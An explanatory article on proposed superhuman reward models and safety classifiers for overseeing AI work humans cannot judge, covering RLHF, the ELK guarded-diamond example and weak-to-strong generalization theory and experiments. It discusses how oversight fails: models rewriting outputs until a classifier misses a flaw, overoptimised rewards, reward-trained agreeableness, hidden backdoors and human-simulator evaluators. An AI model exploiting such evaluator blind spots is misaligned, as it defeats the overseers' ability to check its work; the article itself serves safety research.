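# Superhuman reward models and safety classifiers for overseeing AI behaviour that humans cannot judge

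## What the proposal is and why it cannot yet be tested directly

Superhuman reward models and safety classifiers are proposed AI systems that would judge the behaviour of other AI systems when it is too complicated for people to judge. The usual example comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI. An assistant model writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, and no human can reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the model answers questions about the code honestly, or whether the code is safe to run.

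This is a problem because developers steer today's models largely by human judgement. In the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. In a talk on the work, also called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Collin Burns gave the example of a snippet of code that multiplies its input by two. Anyone can check it by reading it and seeing that an input of two gives four. People cannot check a million lines this way, so the person giving feedback has only an impression to go on. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, by Burns, Ye and colleagues, had already pointed out that a model trained to produce text that people rate highly may produce errors that the raters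 cannot detect.

The proposal is to use a highly capable model to judge AI behaviour that humans cannot. As a reward model, it would give each behaviour a numerical score, and another model would be trained to raise that score. As a safety classifier, it would label outputs or actions safe or unsafe, so that operators can block or review the unsafe ones. Below, "evaluator" means either tool, and "overseen model" means the model whose behaviour it judges. The intuition is that a model that can write complicated code plausibly also knows enough to tell whether that code follows the user's instructions. If so, people would not need to teach it to judge, only to get it to report what it knows, which researchers call elicitation. Burns and colleagues suggest that much more progress on elicitation might make it reliable for some key tasks, which might in turn allow developers to build superhuman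 reward models or safety classifiers and use them to align superhuman models.

Parts of the idea are older. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning a reward function from interaction with the user and then optimising it, because users often understand what they want only implicitly and cannot write it down as a formula. Its research agenda also included ways to establish trust in the resulting systems. A more definite plan came in July 2023 with OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and gave it four years and a fifth of the computing power the company had secured to date. The team wanted AI systems to help evaluate tasks that people find hard to evaluate (scalable oversight). It also wanted to understand how models generalise from tasks that people can supervise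 to tasks that they cannot, which the December 2023 paper went on to study. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still lists, as a prominent long-term challenge, that humans may be unable to supervise or evaluate a system far more capable than they are.

### How a reward model is made

A developer starts with a pretrained language model and replaces its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The training data are comparisons, each containing a conversation, two candidate answers to its last message, and a label recording which answer a person preferred.

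The link between scores and preferences is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. RLHF took it over from outside machine learning, and it is not the only such loan: Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, traces the method partly to economics, philosophy and optimal control. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers B is

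$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \sigma(r_B - r_A), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

Suppose a user asks for a script that deletes temporary files. Answer A deletes everything in the folder and scores 0.4. Answer B first checks which files are temporary and scores 1.6. The difference is 1.2, and $\sigma(1.2)$ is about 0.77, so the reward model predicts that a person would choose B 77% of the time. If the person did choose B, the penalty is small ($-\ln 0.77$, about 0.26) and training slightly widens the gap between the scores. If the person chose A, the penalty is about 1.46 and training narrows the gap. This adjustment is roughly three times as strong, because the model had given that choice only a 23% chance. Over many thousands of comparisons, training arrives at the scores that best predict human choices.

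The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 100.4 and 101.6 would give the same 77%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, concludes that comparison data cannot fix the absolute level of the scores. One must either set a zero point by convention or use only the rankings the reward model produces. A score of 1.6 therefore does not mean that a script is good, let alone safe. Both scripts could be dangerous, and B would still score higher if people found it less alarming.

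Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train the overseen model. One widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, which Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. The overseen model writes a group of answers to the same request, and the algorithm measures each score against the group's average and spread. Four answers with scores of 1.6, 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2 have an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.67, so their relative scores are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely, in proportion to their relative scores. A further term penalises the overseen model for drifting too far from a reference version of itself. The cycle then repeats with new answers.

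Nothing in this procedure measures whether an answer is good. For example, one of two versions of the million-line program might contain a backdoor that nobody can see. If the raters choose that version 70% of the time because its documentation is tidier, the scores that best fit their choices put it ahead by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85, and reinforcement learning will then favour it. The reward model is correct by the standard of its training data. For the proposal to work, the evaluator has to depart from its human labels in cases like this one, and in the right direction.

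### From a score to a verdict

A safety classifier also produces a score, but someone has to set a threshold to turn it into a decision. If the score is an estimated probability that an output is unsafe, the operator might block everything above 0.5. The possible errors are false alarms, which are safe outputs labelled unsafe, and misses, which are unsafe outputs labelled safe.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches 7 of the 10 and raises false alarms on 15 of the 990 safe outputs. At 0.2, it catches 9 but raises 80 false alarms. Which setting is better depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and people have to decide that however accurate the scores are. If the unsafe outputs are programs that could destroy a company's data, 80 needless reviews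 may be acceptable.

The same evaluator can serve as both a safety classifier and a reward model. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), a language model judges answers on ten kinds of harm, including self-harm, help with crime and hate speech. The method compares the probabilities that the judge assigns to variants of the words "safe" and "unsafe", and ignores any text it might write. The result determines the training reward, which is −1 for an unsafe answer, +1.25 for a safe one, and +2.5 for one that is both safe and friendly. The judge is the same model that is being trained. A person could still check this sort of material by reading it.

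A superhuman evaluator, in this setting, is one whose verdicts are right more often than those of the best human judges on the same cases. A classifier that finds backdoors more reliably than the best security reviewers would qualify, even if it were worse than people at everything else. This standard is weaker than it may sound, because accuracy does not show which errors remain. In the invented example, the classifier is right on 98.2% of outputs at the first threshold and 91.9% at the second, while a useless device that labels everything safe is right on 99%. Anyone relying on an evaluator therefore needs to know how often it misses problems, how often it raises false alarms, and on what kinds of cases it makes each error.

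### What the evaluator would judge, and two ways to use it

Burns and colleagues name four judgements that they would like to elicit from a superhuman model:

- Safety: does a given behaviour of an AI system put human lives or well-being at risk in important ways?
- Honesty: is a given statement in natural language true or false?
- Instruction following: does a given behaviour faithfully follow the user's instruction?
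- Code security: does a given piece of code have important vulnerabilities or backdoors, and is it safe to execute?

The four overlap, and they count this as an advantage. Ideally, they note, one would elicit several related concepts and check that the answers agree. If the evaluator rates a program secure but also rates the statement "this program sends data to an outside server" as true, one of the two verdicts deserves a second look. (Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since two verdicts from one model can share an error.)

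They also describe a range of uses. The most modest is an "oracle" that people query by hand. It might help researchers work towards a sturdier solution even if it is not entirely robust itself, presumably because people ask a limited number of questions and can weigh each answer against what else they know. In the most ambitious use, the elicited judgement is robust enough to serve as a reward model that can be optimised safely. They leave the feasibility of this to future work. Their own experiments measured how accurate reward models were but did not train another model against them.

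Most of the practical interest is in using the evaluator as a reward model during training or as a safety classifier at test time, when the overseen model is in use. Its errors do different damage in each role, even at the same error rate.

At test time, each error affects one output. A miss lets an unsafe program through and a false alarm blocks a harmless one, but neither changes the overseen model. If operators discover a weakness, they can change the threshold the same day or send more cases to human reviewers.

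When an evaluator is used in training, its errors shape the overseen model. Suppose the evaluator misses backdoors that are spread across several files, and one program in a thousand contains such a backdoor. If the developer only uses the evaluator to filter outputs, those few programs get through. As a reward model, however, the evaluator scores them as if they were clean, and if they also have some feature that it scores highly, each round of training makes such programs more common. By the end they may be the norm, and they will remain so after the developer switches the evaluator off. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* gives a simpler example, in which a reward model that assigns high scores to any agreeable answer may train the overseen model to agree with users regardless of the facts. False alarms teach the overseen model to avoid harmless behaviour. With enough training,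 the score can rise while real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

The distinction between the two uses is less clear when the overseen model gets more than one try. If a classifier misses 1% of unsafe attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred gets through is about 63%. A system that rewrites its output until the classifier accepts it is searching for the classifier's mistakes, even without any training. So an evaluator used at test time can make more errors than a reward model and still be useful, but how many more depends on how hard the overseen model or its user tries to get past it.

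### The assumptions behind the plan

Burns and colleagues treat the evaluator as one part of a larger plan, which they take from Leike and Sutskever. Developers first align a model capable enough to automate alignment research, using the most scalable techniques available. They check the model with tools such as interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). Then they have it do the research needed to align much smarter models. Methods like those of Burns and colleagues belong to the first step, and they expect even this first model to be superhuman in important ways.

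In an appendix they set out what a plan of this kind takes for granted:

- Pretrained models, before any further training, will be highly intelligent but will not have long-term goals of their own, and so will not behave well merely as a strategy for pursuing such goals later.
- Either a small amount of optimisation against the elicited judgements is enough to solve alignment, or developers can make those judgements robust against overoptimisation.
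- The superhuman model has some suitable concept, such as honesty, that extends to new cases as people would endorse if they understood everything the model understands. The concept is also natural enough to the model that eliciting it is feasible.
- Somewhat superhuman models will exist for long enough before vastly superhuman ones arrive that people can use them to finish the work.
- The first models able to automate alignment research in practice will be only moderately superhuman. The gap between supervisor and model might be, for example, at most four orders of magnitude of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods).
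- Nobody has to settle hard philosophical questions about human values, or about how to combine different people's values, before aligning a research model well enough to avoid the most catastrophic outcomes.

They call the list non-exhaustive, and they say that they do not regard the assumptions as necessarily valid by default.

### Why there is no direct evidence

The evaluator cannot yet be tested directly because nobody has the ground truth for cases that people cannot judge. Ground truth is the correct verdict on a case, whether or not any human can tell what it is. A direct test would compare the evaluator's verdicts on a large set of these cases with the ground truth and count the misses and false alarms. Burns and colleagues score their own experiments against ground truth, but they acknowledge in a footnote to their method that no such labels will exist for tasks that humans cannot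 evaluate. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied their paper, also acknowledges that researchers cannot study the problem directly today.

In his talk, Burns said that broadly superhuman models did not exist yet, and that even if they had, researchers would not have known how to measure whether they were aligned. The first obstacle shrinks as models improve, but the measurement problem remains because a more capable overseen model produces more work that nobody can check.

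Human labels cannot show whether an evaluator's judgement is better than that of humans. Suppose expert reviewers give the right verdict on 80% of a set of hard yes-or-no cases, and a developer tests two evaluators against the reviewers' labels. A flawless evaluator agrees with the reviewers only where they are right, so it scores 80%. A human simulator, an evaluator that has learned to predict what a human would say, including mistakes, can score 100%. The test ranks the simulator above the flawless evaluator, and by the widest margin on the cases where a superhuman evaluator would be most useful. Examining the disagreements does not help much either. When an evaluator labels a program unsafe and every reviewer has passed it, the evaluator may have found a real flaw or may be wrong. The reviewers cannot tell which unless it can point to a flaw they can confirm, in which case they could judge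 the program after all.

Some tasks have answers that can be checked without human judgement. A computer can compare the solution to a mathematics problem with a known result, or run a program against a set of tests. Yang and colleagues describe how much recent progress in reasoning models relies on rewards from such checks, and they list formal proofs, game outcomes and observable changes in an environment as further sources of feedback. These checks are only partly sufficient for safety verdicts. A test shows that a program does what the test checks for, but a backdoor is designed so that ordinary tests do not trigger it. Running the program and waiting could also reveal whether it is dangerous, but the classifier is meant to determine this before the program is run.

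A member of the audience at Burns's talk raised the same difficulty, asking how anyone can know that a model has generalised as humans intended if humans provide the labels. Burns had no full answer. He suspected that researchers could estimate reliability without labels by checking how tightly the training data constrain the model's behaviour. If many ways of extending the labels fit equally well but lead to different predictions, nobody should trust the one the model learned. The paper similarly argues that strong benchmark results alone will not create enough trust for high-stakes use, and that researchers also need to understand when and why a method works.

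Meanwhile, researchers can work with substitutes, which are cases that resemble the target in some respect and whose answers somebody knows. Burns and colleagues call a setup analogous if its results do not rest on assumptions that will break down for future models, and by that standard every substitute is imperfect in its own way. Mathematical work asks under what conditions a model trained on flawed labels can become more accurate than the labels. In experiments like those of Burns and colleagues, a weak model supervises a strong one in place of a human, and the experimenters keep the true answers for scoring. The strong models outperformed their supervisors, though only slightly on reward modelling. Other experimenters supply labels only for easy cases, or none at all, and then score the model on hard cases whose answers they know. Some studies use human judges on questions that experts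 or records can settle. Other experiments train a model hard against an evaluator to see how long true quality keeps rising with the score. Some researchers deliberately plant a fault in a model so that they know what an evaluator should find, an approach OpenAI had already included in its July 2023 plan. Finally, companies already run safety classifiers on live traffic and can count their errors, mostly on cases that a person can still judge.

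## Theory: when flawed labels can produce a better judge

The proposal needs an evaluator that differs from its human labels where the labels are wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explained why ordinary training might not produce one. Since then, theorists have worked out several sets of conditions under which it would.

### The guarded diamond

Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and mechanical devices. Its predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what a camera will show. People judge the forecast footage, a model learns to predict their judgements, and the system searches for the actions whose footage people would rate best. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the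 footage would look just as good.

The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, or it could not predict what a tampered camera will show. One could therefore attach a reporter, which shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People cannot reliably answer these questions for action sequences they don't understand, so the obvious approach is to train the reporter on easy sequences, in which a weak AI operates the building, any tampering is blatant, and people can label the results with confidence.

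Two different reporters would do well in this training. A direct reporter (the 2021 report calls it a direct translator) translates the predictor's internal account of events into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the direct reporter finds the diamond and answers "on the pedestal" or "in the robber's bag". A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the actions and the footage alone. On the easy cases, the two give identical answers, so they have identical training loss. On the hard cases, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe whenever the footage would convince a person that it is. If a labeller ever makes a mistake, only the simulator reproduces it, so the simulator gets the lower loss.

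Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious whether training would produce the simulator or a reporter that simply translates. They find the translator plausible, since the predictor has already done the difficult computation. They reject a training strategy if they can describe one coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely. Someone who only wants an evaluator that usually works could reasonably accept a strategy that fails this test.

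The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a later contest for solutions, include one way to break the tie. If the camera shows the same thing whether the diamond is safe or gone, a human simulator has to give the same answer in both cases. The strategy is therefore to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to what is actually happening. This doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a reporter could earn the same reward by responding to irrelevant details of the situation.

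### Twenty wrong labels in a hundred

Suppose reviewers label 50 safe programs and 50 unsafe ones, and get 20 of the 100 wrong. As with the reward model above, the training penalty for each program is $-\ln$ of the probability the evaluator gave to the reviewers' label.

If the 20 errors are random, nothing about a program predicts whether its label is wrong. The direct reporter matches 80 labels, and it minimises its total penalty, at about 50, by giving each verdict a probability of 80%. A human simulator cannot learn a rule that improves on this, because the best guess about what a careless reviewer will say is the correct answer, with 80% confidence. A model could lower the penalty by memorising the 20 errors, but that would not help it predict the labels of new programs. On new programs, the simulator and the direct reporter give the same verdicts, and both can be more accurate than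 the labels they learned from.

Now suppose that all 20 errors are on programs with backdoors spread across several files, which the reviewers labelled safe. The rule "label unsafe programs unsafe, unless the flaw is a backdoor spread across files" matches all 100 labels, so its penalty is close to zero. The direct reporter's penalty is still about 50. More data of the same kind widens this gap, to about 5,000 with 10,000 programs and 2,000 such errors. The simulator would also score higher on a test against the reviewers' own labels.

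Human errors about superhuman behaviour would probably look more like the second case, since people tend to miss things for reasons that they share. The example does assume, however, that the exception is easy to learn. A model might have a ready-made concept of a backdoor and no simple way to represent "a backdoor that a reviewer would miss", in which case training could still settle on the direct reporter. The positive results below all depend, in one way or another, on something that stops the student from copying its supervisor's mistakes. (The supervisor is whoever or whatever supplies the labels, and the student is the model that learns from them.)

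### Improvement measured by disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved the simplest such result. The student predicts a number, such as a risk score, and training picks the version of the student that comes closest to the supervisor's labels. Let "error" mean the average squared difference from the truth, and let "misfit" mean the average squared difference between the student and the supervisor. Then, under conditions given below,

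$$\text{error}_{\text{student}} \;\le\; \text{error}_{\text{supervisor}} - \text{misfit}.$$

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.06, the student's error is at most 0.14.

The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The functions the student could become form a region that contains the truth but not the supervisor. The trained student is the point in this region nearest the supervisor. The region is convex, meaning that any mixture of two functions in it is also in it, so the straight line from the student to the truth stays inside. If the angle at the student, between the truth and the supervisor, were less than 90 degrees, a small step along that line would reach a point closer to the supervisor, and the student would not be the nearest point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the squared distance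 from supervisor to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

The geometry also shows that the student avoids only the part of the supervisor's error that lies outside its region, which it cannot reproduce. If the supervisor's own function lies inside the region, the student copies it exactly. The misfit is then zero, and the guarantee is only that the student is no worse than its supervisor. This happens with the human simulator, since a model that can represent "safe unless the flaw is one reviewers would catch" fits the labels perfectly and judges no better than the reviewers.

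The theorem puts no condition at all on the supervisor's errors, which may be as systematic as one likes. Its conditions concern the student and the data:

- The target is a number and the error is squared. A safety verdict is usually a choice between two labels.
- The student's region is convex. This holds if training adjusts only the final linear layer of a network, but it generally fails if training adjusts the whole network.
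- The region contains the truth. For a superhuman evaluator, this means that some simple readout of the model's internal features gives the correct verdict, which is much the same as assuming that elicitation is possible.
- Training finds the best fit to the supervisor over the full distribution of cases, and all the averages refer to that distribution.

The third condition conflicts with the aim of keeping the student from copying the reviewers' mistakes, because a more capable student is more likely to be able to learn both the truth and those mistakes.

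Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for finite data and for a region that comes within a squared distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth. This version adds error terms, one proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and others that shrink as the fourth root of the number of labels grows. Leaving constants aside, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 adds 0.1, which more than cancels the gain of 0.06. Halving the other terms takes sixteen times as many labels.

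In their experiments on synthetic data, the student's improvement was almost exactly equal to the misfit. The pattern also held on three datasets of molecular properties, but the guarantee's added terms were clearly not small for one supervisor on a solubility dataset. There, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was −0.89, which is impossible as a limit on a squared error, and the student's actual error was 1.39. When they reversed the roles, so that the supervisor had the better internal features, the misfit matched the amount by which the student got worse. The same happened when they gave a larger network too little pretraining data. A misfit of 0.06 can therefore be a gain or a loss, depending on whose features are better, and an observer without ground truth cannot tell which from the misfit alone.

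Later theorems relax some of these conditions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality to a family of loss functions that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, so it can apply to safe-or-unsafe verdicts. For non-convex regions, the paper considers mixtures of several students and adds an error term that shrinks to zero as the number of students grows.

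*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) derives a much weaker limit that does not need the first theorem's geometric assumptions. The student's error is at most $(\sqrt{\text{error}_{\text{supervisor}}} + \sqrt{\text{misfit}})^2$. For a supervisor error of 0.20 and misfit of 0.06, as before, the maximum is 0.48, and the same reasoning in reverse gives a minimum of 0.04. The first theorem guarantees an improvement to 0.14 from these numbers, but without its assumptions, this limit allows a student with more than twice its supervisor's error.

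### Errors that vary and errors that everyone shares

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) drops both the convex region and the requirement that it contain the truth. Instead, it treats the supervisor as partly random, since different training data would have produced a different one. The guarantee is stronger the closer the student comes to the average of all the supervisors that might have led to it.

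For squared error, their inequality is the same as before with a residual added, equal to

$$2 \times \sqrt{\text{error}_{\text{student}}} \times (\text{typical distance between student and average supervisor}).$$

If the student's error is 0.14 and the typical distance is 0.1, the residual is about 0.075. This exceeds the misfit of 0.06, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. If the student matches the average exactly, the residual is zero. The guarantee also holds only on average over many training runs, so it does not apply to any one student.

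A student that matches the supervisors' average rating removes variance, the part of the error that differs from one supervisor to the next, but keeps bias, the part they have in common. Suppose a program's true risk is 0.8 and three equally likely supervisors would rate it 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Their average squared error is about 0.027, and a student that gives the mean rating has no error. Now suppose they would rate it 0.0, 0.2 and 0.4 because they all miss the same flaw. Their average squared error is about 0.387, and the student's is 0.36. In both cases the improvement is about 0.027, which equals the misfit. If every reviewer would pass a backdoor for the same reason, matching their average will not produce a judge that catches it.

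A more capable student does not necessarily copy its supervisor more. In one regression model, Xu and colleagues prove that as the student grows, the residual vanishes while the misfit settles at a positive value, so a large enough student will beat its supervisor on average. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also identify three ways a student can beat its supervisor in simple models. Two involve regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting noise. The student can compensate for a supervisor that had too little regularisation, or use a form that suits the task better. In the third, the student learns easy, task-specific features from the supervisor and relies on its own pretraining for hard features that the supervisor cannot capture. This is the closest to what a superhuman evaluator would have to do, because it adds knowledge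 that the labels lack. The results hold for ridge regression and a simplified nonlinear model, and nobody has shown that large language models satisfy their assumptions.

Xu and colleagues' analysis of cross-entropy suggests that a student gains more when its predictions are more confident, but a student can also be confidently wrong. Osooli and colleagues measured how many of a student's errors are confident ones on cases where the supervisor is unsure. Across four training procedures and two datasets of human preferences about AI answers, the variance of the student's predictions was most strongly associated with such errors. They suggest using this variance as an early warning, but their ground truth was human preference labels, so they have tested it only on cases where human judgments count as correct.

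### Correction by neighbouring cases

A wrong label can also conflict with correct labels on similar cases. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) bases its theory on such conflicts. It defines a neighbourhood for every case, such as all the fluent paraphrases of a text. Suppose a reviewer has mislabelled one program but correctly labelled several close variants of it. A student that treats them all alike cannot copy the mistake without also getting the variants wrong, so its training loss is lower if it gives the mislabelled program the correct label.

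The theorem requires the following, and each requirement raises a question about human errors on superhuman work.

- *The wrongly labelled cases have enough correctly labelled neighbours.* The condition, called expansion, has a strength $c$. Roughly, if a large enough group makes up half of the correctly labelled cases, its neighbours must include more than $c/2$ of the wrongly labelled ones. Scattered slips would probably meet this. A whole kind of attack that no reviewer has ever recognised would not, unless it closely resembles attacks that they do recognise.
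- *The student gives most cases the same verdict as their neighbours.* A human simulator breaks this condition if the neighbours of a hidden backdoor are visible ones, because it flags the visible ones and passes the hidden one. So the condition assumes away the failure that Christiano and colleagues describe.
- *The supervisor is wrong on fewer than half of the cases in each class.* In the example above the reviewers missed 20 of 50 unsafe programs, or 40%, which is acceptable. If only 35 of the 100 programs had been unsafe, the same 20 misses would have been 57% of them and the theorem would not apply, although the reviewers would still have been right on 80% of all the programs.
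- *The student fits the supervisor's labels fairly well.* This is easy to check, because it only involves the labels people have.

If $\alpha$ is the supervisor's error rate within a class, and $r$ is the share of cases on which the student is inconsistent with any neighbour, the student's error in that class is at most

$$\frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\, r \;+\; \text{disagreement with labels} \;+\; \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right).$$

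For the unsafe programs, $\alpha = 0.4$. If $c$ is 0.8 and a perfectly consistent student disagrees with 30% of the labels, its error is at most 0.22, compared with the reviewers' 0.40. If the student is inconsistent on just 5% of cases, the first term adds 0.2 and the limit rises to 0.42, which is above the reviewers' error. As $\alpha$ approaches one half, even tiny inconsistencies make the guarantee useless. A variant of the theorem allows some inconsistency within neighbourhoods but requires a stricter form of expansion.

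A second theorem covers cases that the supervisor left unlabelled, which more closely resemble programs that no human can judge. It requires these cases to have enough neighbours among the correctly labelled cases, and its tighter version also requires enough among the wrongly labelled ones. The student must again be consistent across neighbours and fit the existing labels. A million-line program is unlikely to be a close variant of anything a reviewer has confidently judged, at least in the way that a paraphrase is a close variant of a sentence. The neighbour condition might still hold if closeness is measured in the model's internal representation, but that depends on the representation grouping programs by how safe they are.

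Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews, using a crude supervisor that counted the words "incredible" and "horrible" and gave no label when the counts were equal. On negative reviews the supervisor was wrong 11% of the time and the student 4%. On positive reviews the supervisor was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%. Measured expansion was much lower for positive reviews (about 0.50, against 0.85), and the calculated limits correctly indicated an improvement for negative reviews and no guarantee for positive ones. On reviews the supervisor left unlabelled, the student was wrong 16% of the time for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. But the experimenters needed the true labels to identify the supervisor's mistakes and measure expansion, so nobody could repeat the measurement on the cases that a superhuman evaluator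 is meant to judge.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this theory. It attributes correction to cases that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one, and suggests that useful neighbours might come from these cases. For example, a program might have an obvious flaw and a subtle one. The reviewer labels it unsafe because of the obvious flaw, the student learns that the subtle flaw also goes with that label, and later it may recognise the subtle flaw alone. This requires enough programs with both flaws, and it seems unlikely to work if reviewers have labelled as safe many programs that have only the subtle flaw.

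### How many true answers an AI judge can save

Suppose a developer wants to use an AI judge to estimate how often a model's outputs are safe. The judge is biased, but it can label outputs with far less effort than it takes to obtain ground-truth answers. A standard remedy is to run the judge on many outputs, obtain true answers for a few, and use those few to correct the bias. If the judge passes 90% of 10,000 outputs, and its pass rate on 200 checked outputs is six points above the true rate, the corrected estimate is 84%.

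*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how many true answers this can save. For yes-or-no scores, the best possible saving is a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If the judge is right at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the overseen model's outputs are good, $\rho^2$ is at most one half. The saving is then at most a factor of two, so a measurement that takes 1,000 true answers without the judge takes at least 500 with it, no matter how many verdicts the judge gives.

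The saving is often less than that. Say 950 of 1,000 outputs are safe, and the judge passes 890 of those and flags 40 of the 50 unsafe ones. The judge is right 93% of the time, but the saving is only a factor of 1.4. Dorner and colleagues ran tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. They found that the factor stayed below two with yes-or-no verdicts, except when leading models judged a far weaker one.

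The limit applies to unbiased estimates from randomly chosen cases, made without a model of how the judge behaves on particular inputs. Smarter sampling can help a little. The important exception is a judge that is better at judging than the overseen model is at its task, because judging is easier or because the judge has special training. With the standard correction method, a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the overseen model could reduce the number of true answers needed by up to a factor of twenty. A superhuman evaluator might well be such a judge, so the theorem is not a reason to avoid building one. But the reduction is finite unless the judge is perfect. Even a twentyfold reduction from 1,000 true answers leaves 50 to collect. For behaviour that no human can judge, 50 may not be available, and there may be none with which to measure the reduction.

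They also show how a judge can misrank models better than itself. For example, a judge could answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, while model A gets those 80 and 5 others right, and model B gets the same 80 and 15 others right. Scoring the models against the judge's answers counts each additional correct answer as a mistake, so A scores 95 and B scores 85, which reverses their true ranking.

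Two papers from 2026 make the dependence on trusted answers more explicit. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* concludes that removing a judge's bias requires an assumption that cannot be confirmed from its verdicts alone. For example, a judge that prefers longer answers may be biased towards length, or the longer answers may be better. A few trusted labels can test the assumption. Alternatively, the experimenter can control how each item is presented, for example by showing the same content in a long and a short form. That works for presentation bias, but it would not reveal that a judge overlooks a type of backdoor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that a correction may not hold equally well for every model under comparison. For example, a developer who measured a six-point bias on last year's model cannot assume the same bias on this year's.

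### What a theorem can establish about a future evaluator

The positive results show that a model can, in principle, judge better than the people who labelled its data. A developer can measure some of the quantities these results depend on without ground truth, even for programs nobody understands, such as how far the evaluator departs from its labels and whether it treats small variants of a program alike. For those same programs, the developer cannot measure others, including the reviewers' true error rate and the number of mislabelled programs that have correctly labelled neighbours. The theorems show that an evaluator would be reliable if human errors met certain conditions, but whether they do is an empirical question. The next section covers experiments that vary the structure of a supervisor's errors and measure the effect.

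The guarantees also apply only to average error, so they can hide rare errors, as an overall accuracy figure can. If one program in a thousand is dangerous, and the error on any program is at most 1, an evaluator could be wrong about every dangerous program and add only 0.001 to its average error.

Finally, each guarantee holds only for a fixed distribution of cases. That may be enough for a safety classifier whose inputs stay much the same, but not for a reward model, because training changes what the overseen model writes. None of these theorems bounds the evaluator's error on every output that training could reach, which a guarantee for reward models would require.

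## Experiments in which a weak model supervises a strong one

Burns and colleagues devised a setup in which a small model replaces the human supervisor of a much larger model. Experimenters can then measure whether the larger model corrects its supervisor's mistakes or copies them.

### Three models and one ratio

Suppose the task is to decide whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. The experiment has four steps.

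1. *Make the weak supervisor.* The experimenters split the questions into two halves and fine-tune (further train) a small pretrained model on the first half, using the true labels.
2. *Collect its labels.* The small model judges the second half. Its verdicts, mistakes included, are the weak labels.
3. *Train the strong student.* The experimenters fine-tune a large pretrained model on the second half, using only the weak labels.
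4. *Find the strong ceiling.* They fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels, to estimate how well it can do the task with perfect supervision.

They then test all three models on new questions and calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

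If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero, and one that matched the ceiling would have 100%. The ratio is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor. It can also exceed 100%, because the ceiling is one trained model and another may beat it.

PGR lets researchers compare very different tasks, but it doesn't show the size of the gap. A supervisor at 89%, a student at 89.5% and a ceiling of 90% also give a PGR of 50%, although the student improves on the supervisor by only half a point. A student with a high PGR can still be a poor judge. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is only 70%, a student that scores 69.7% has a PGR of 97% but gets about three in ten cases wrong.

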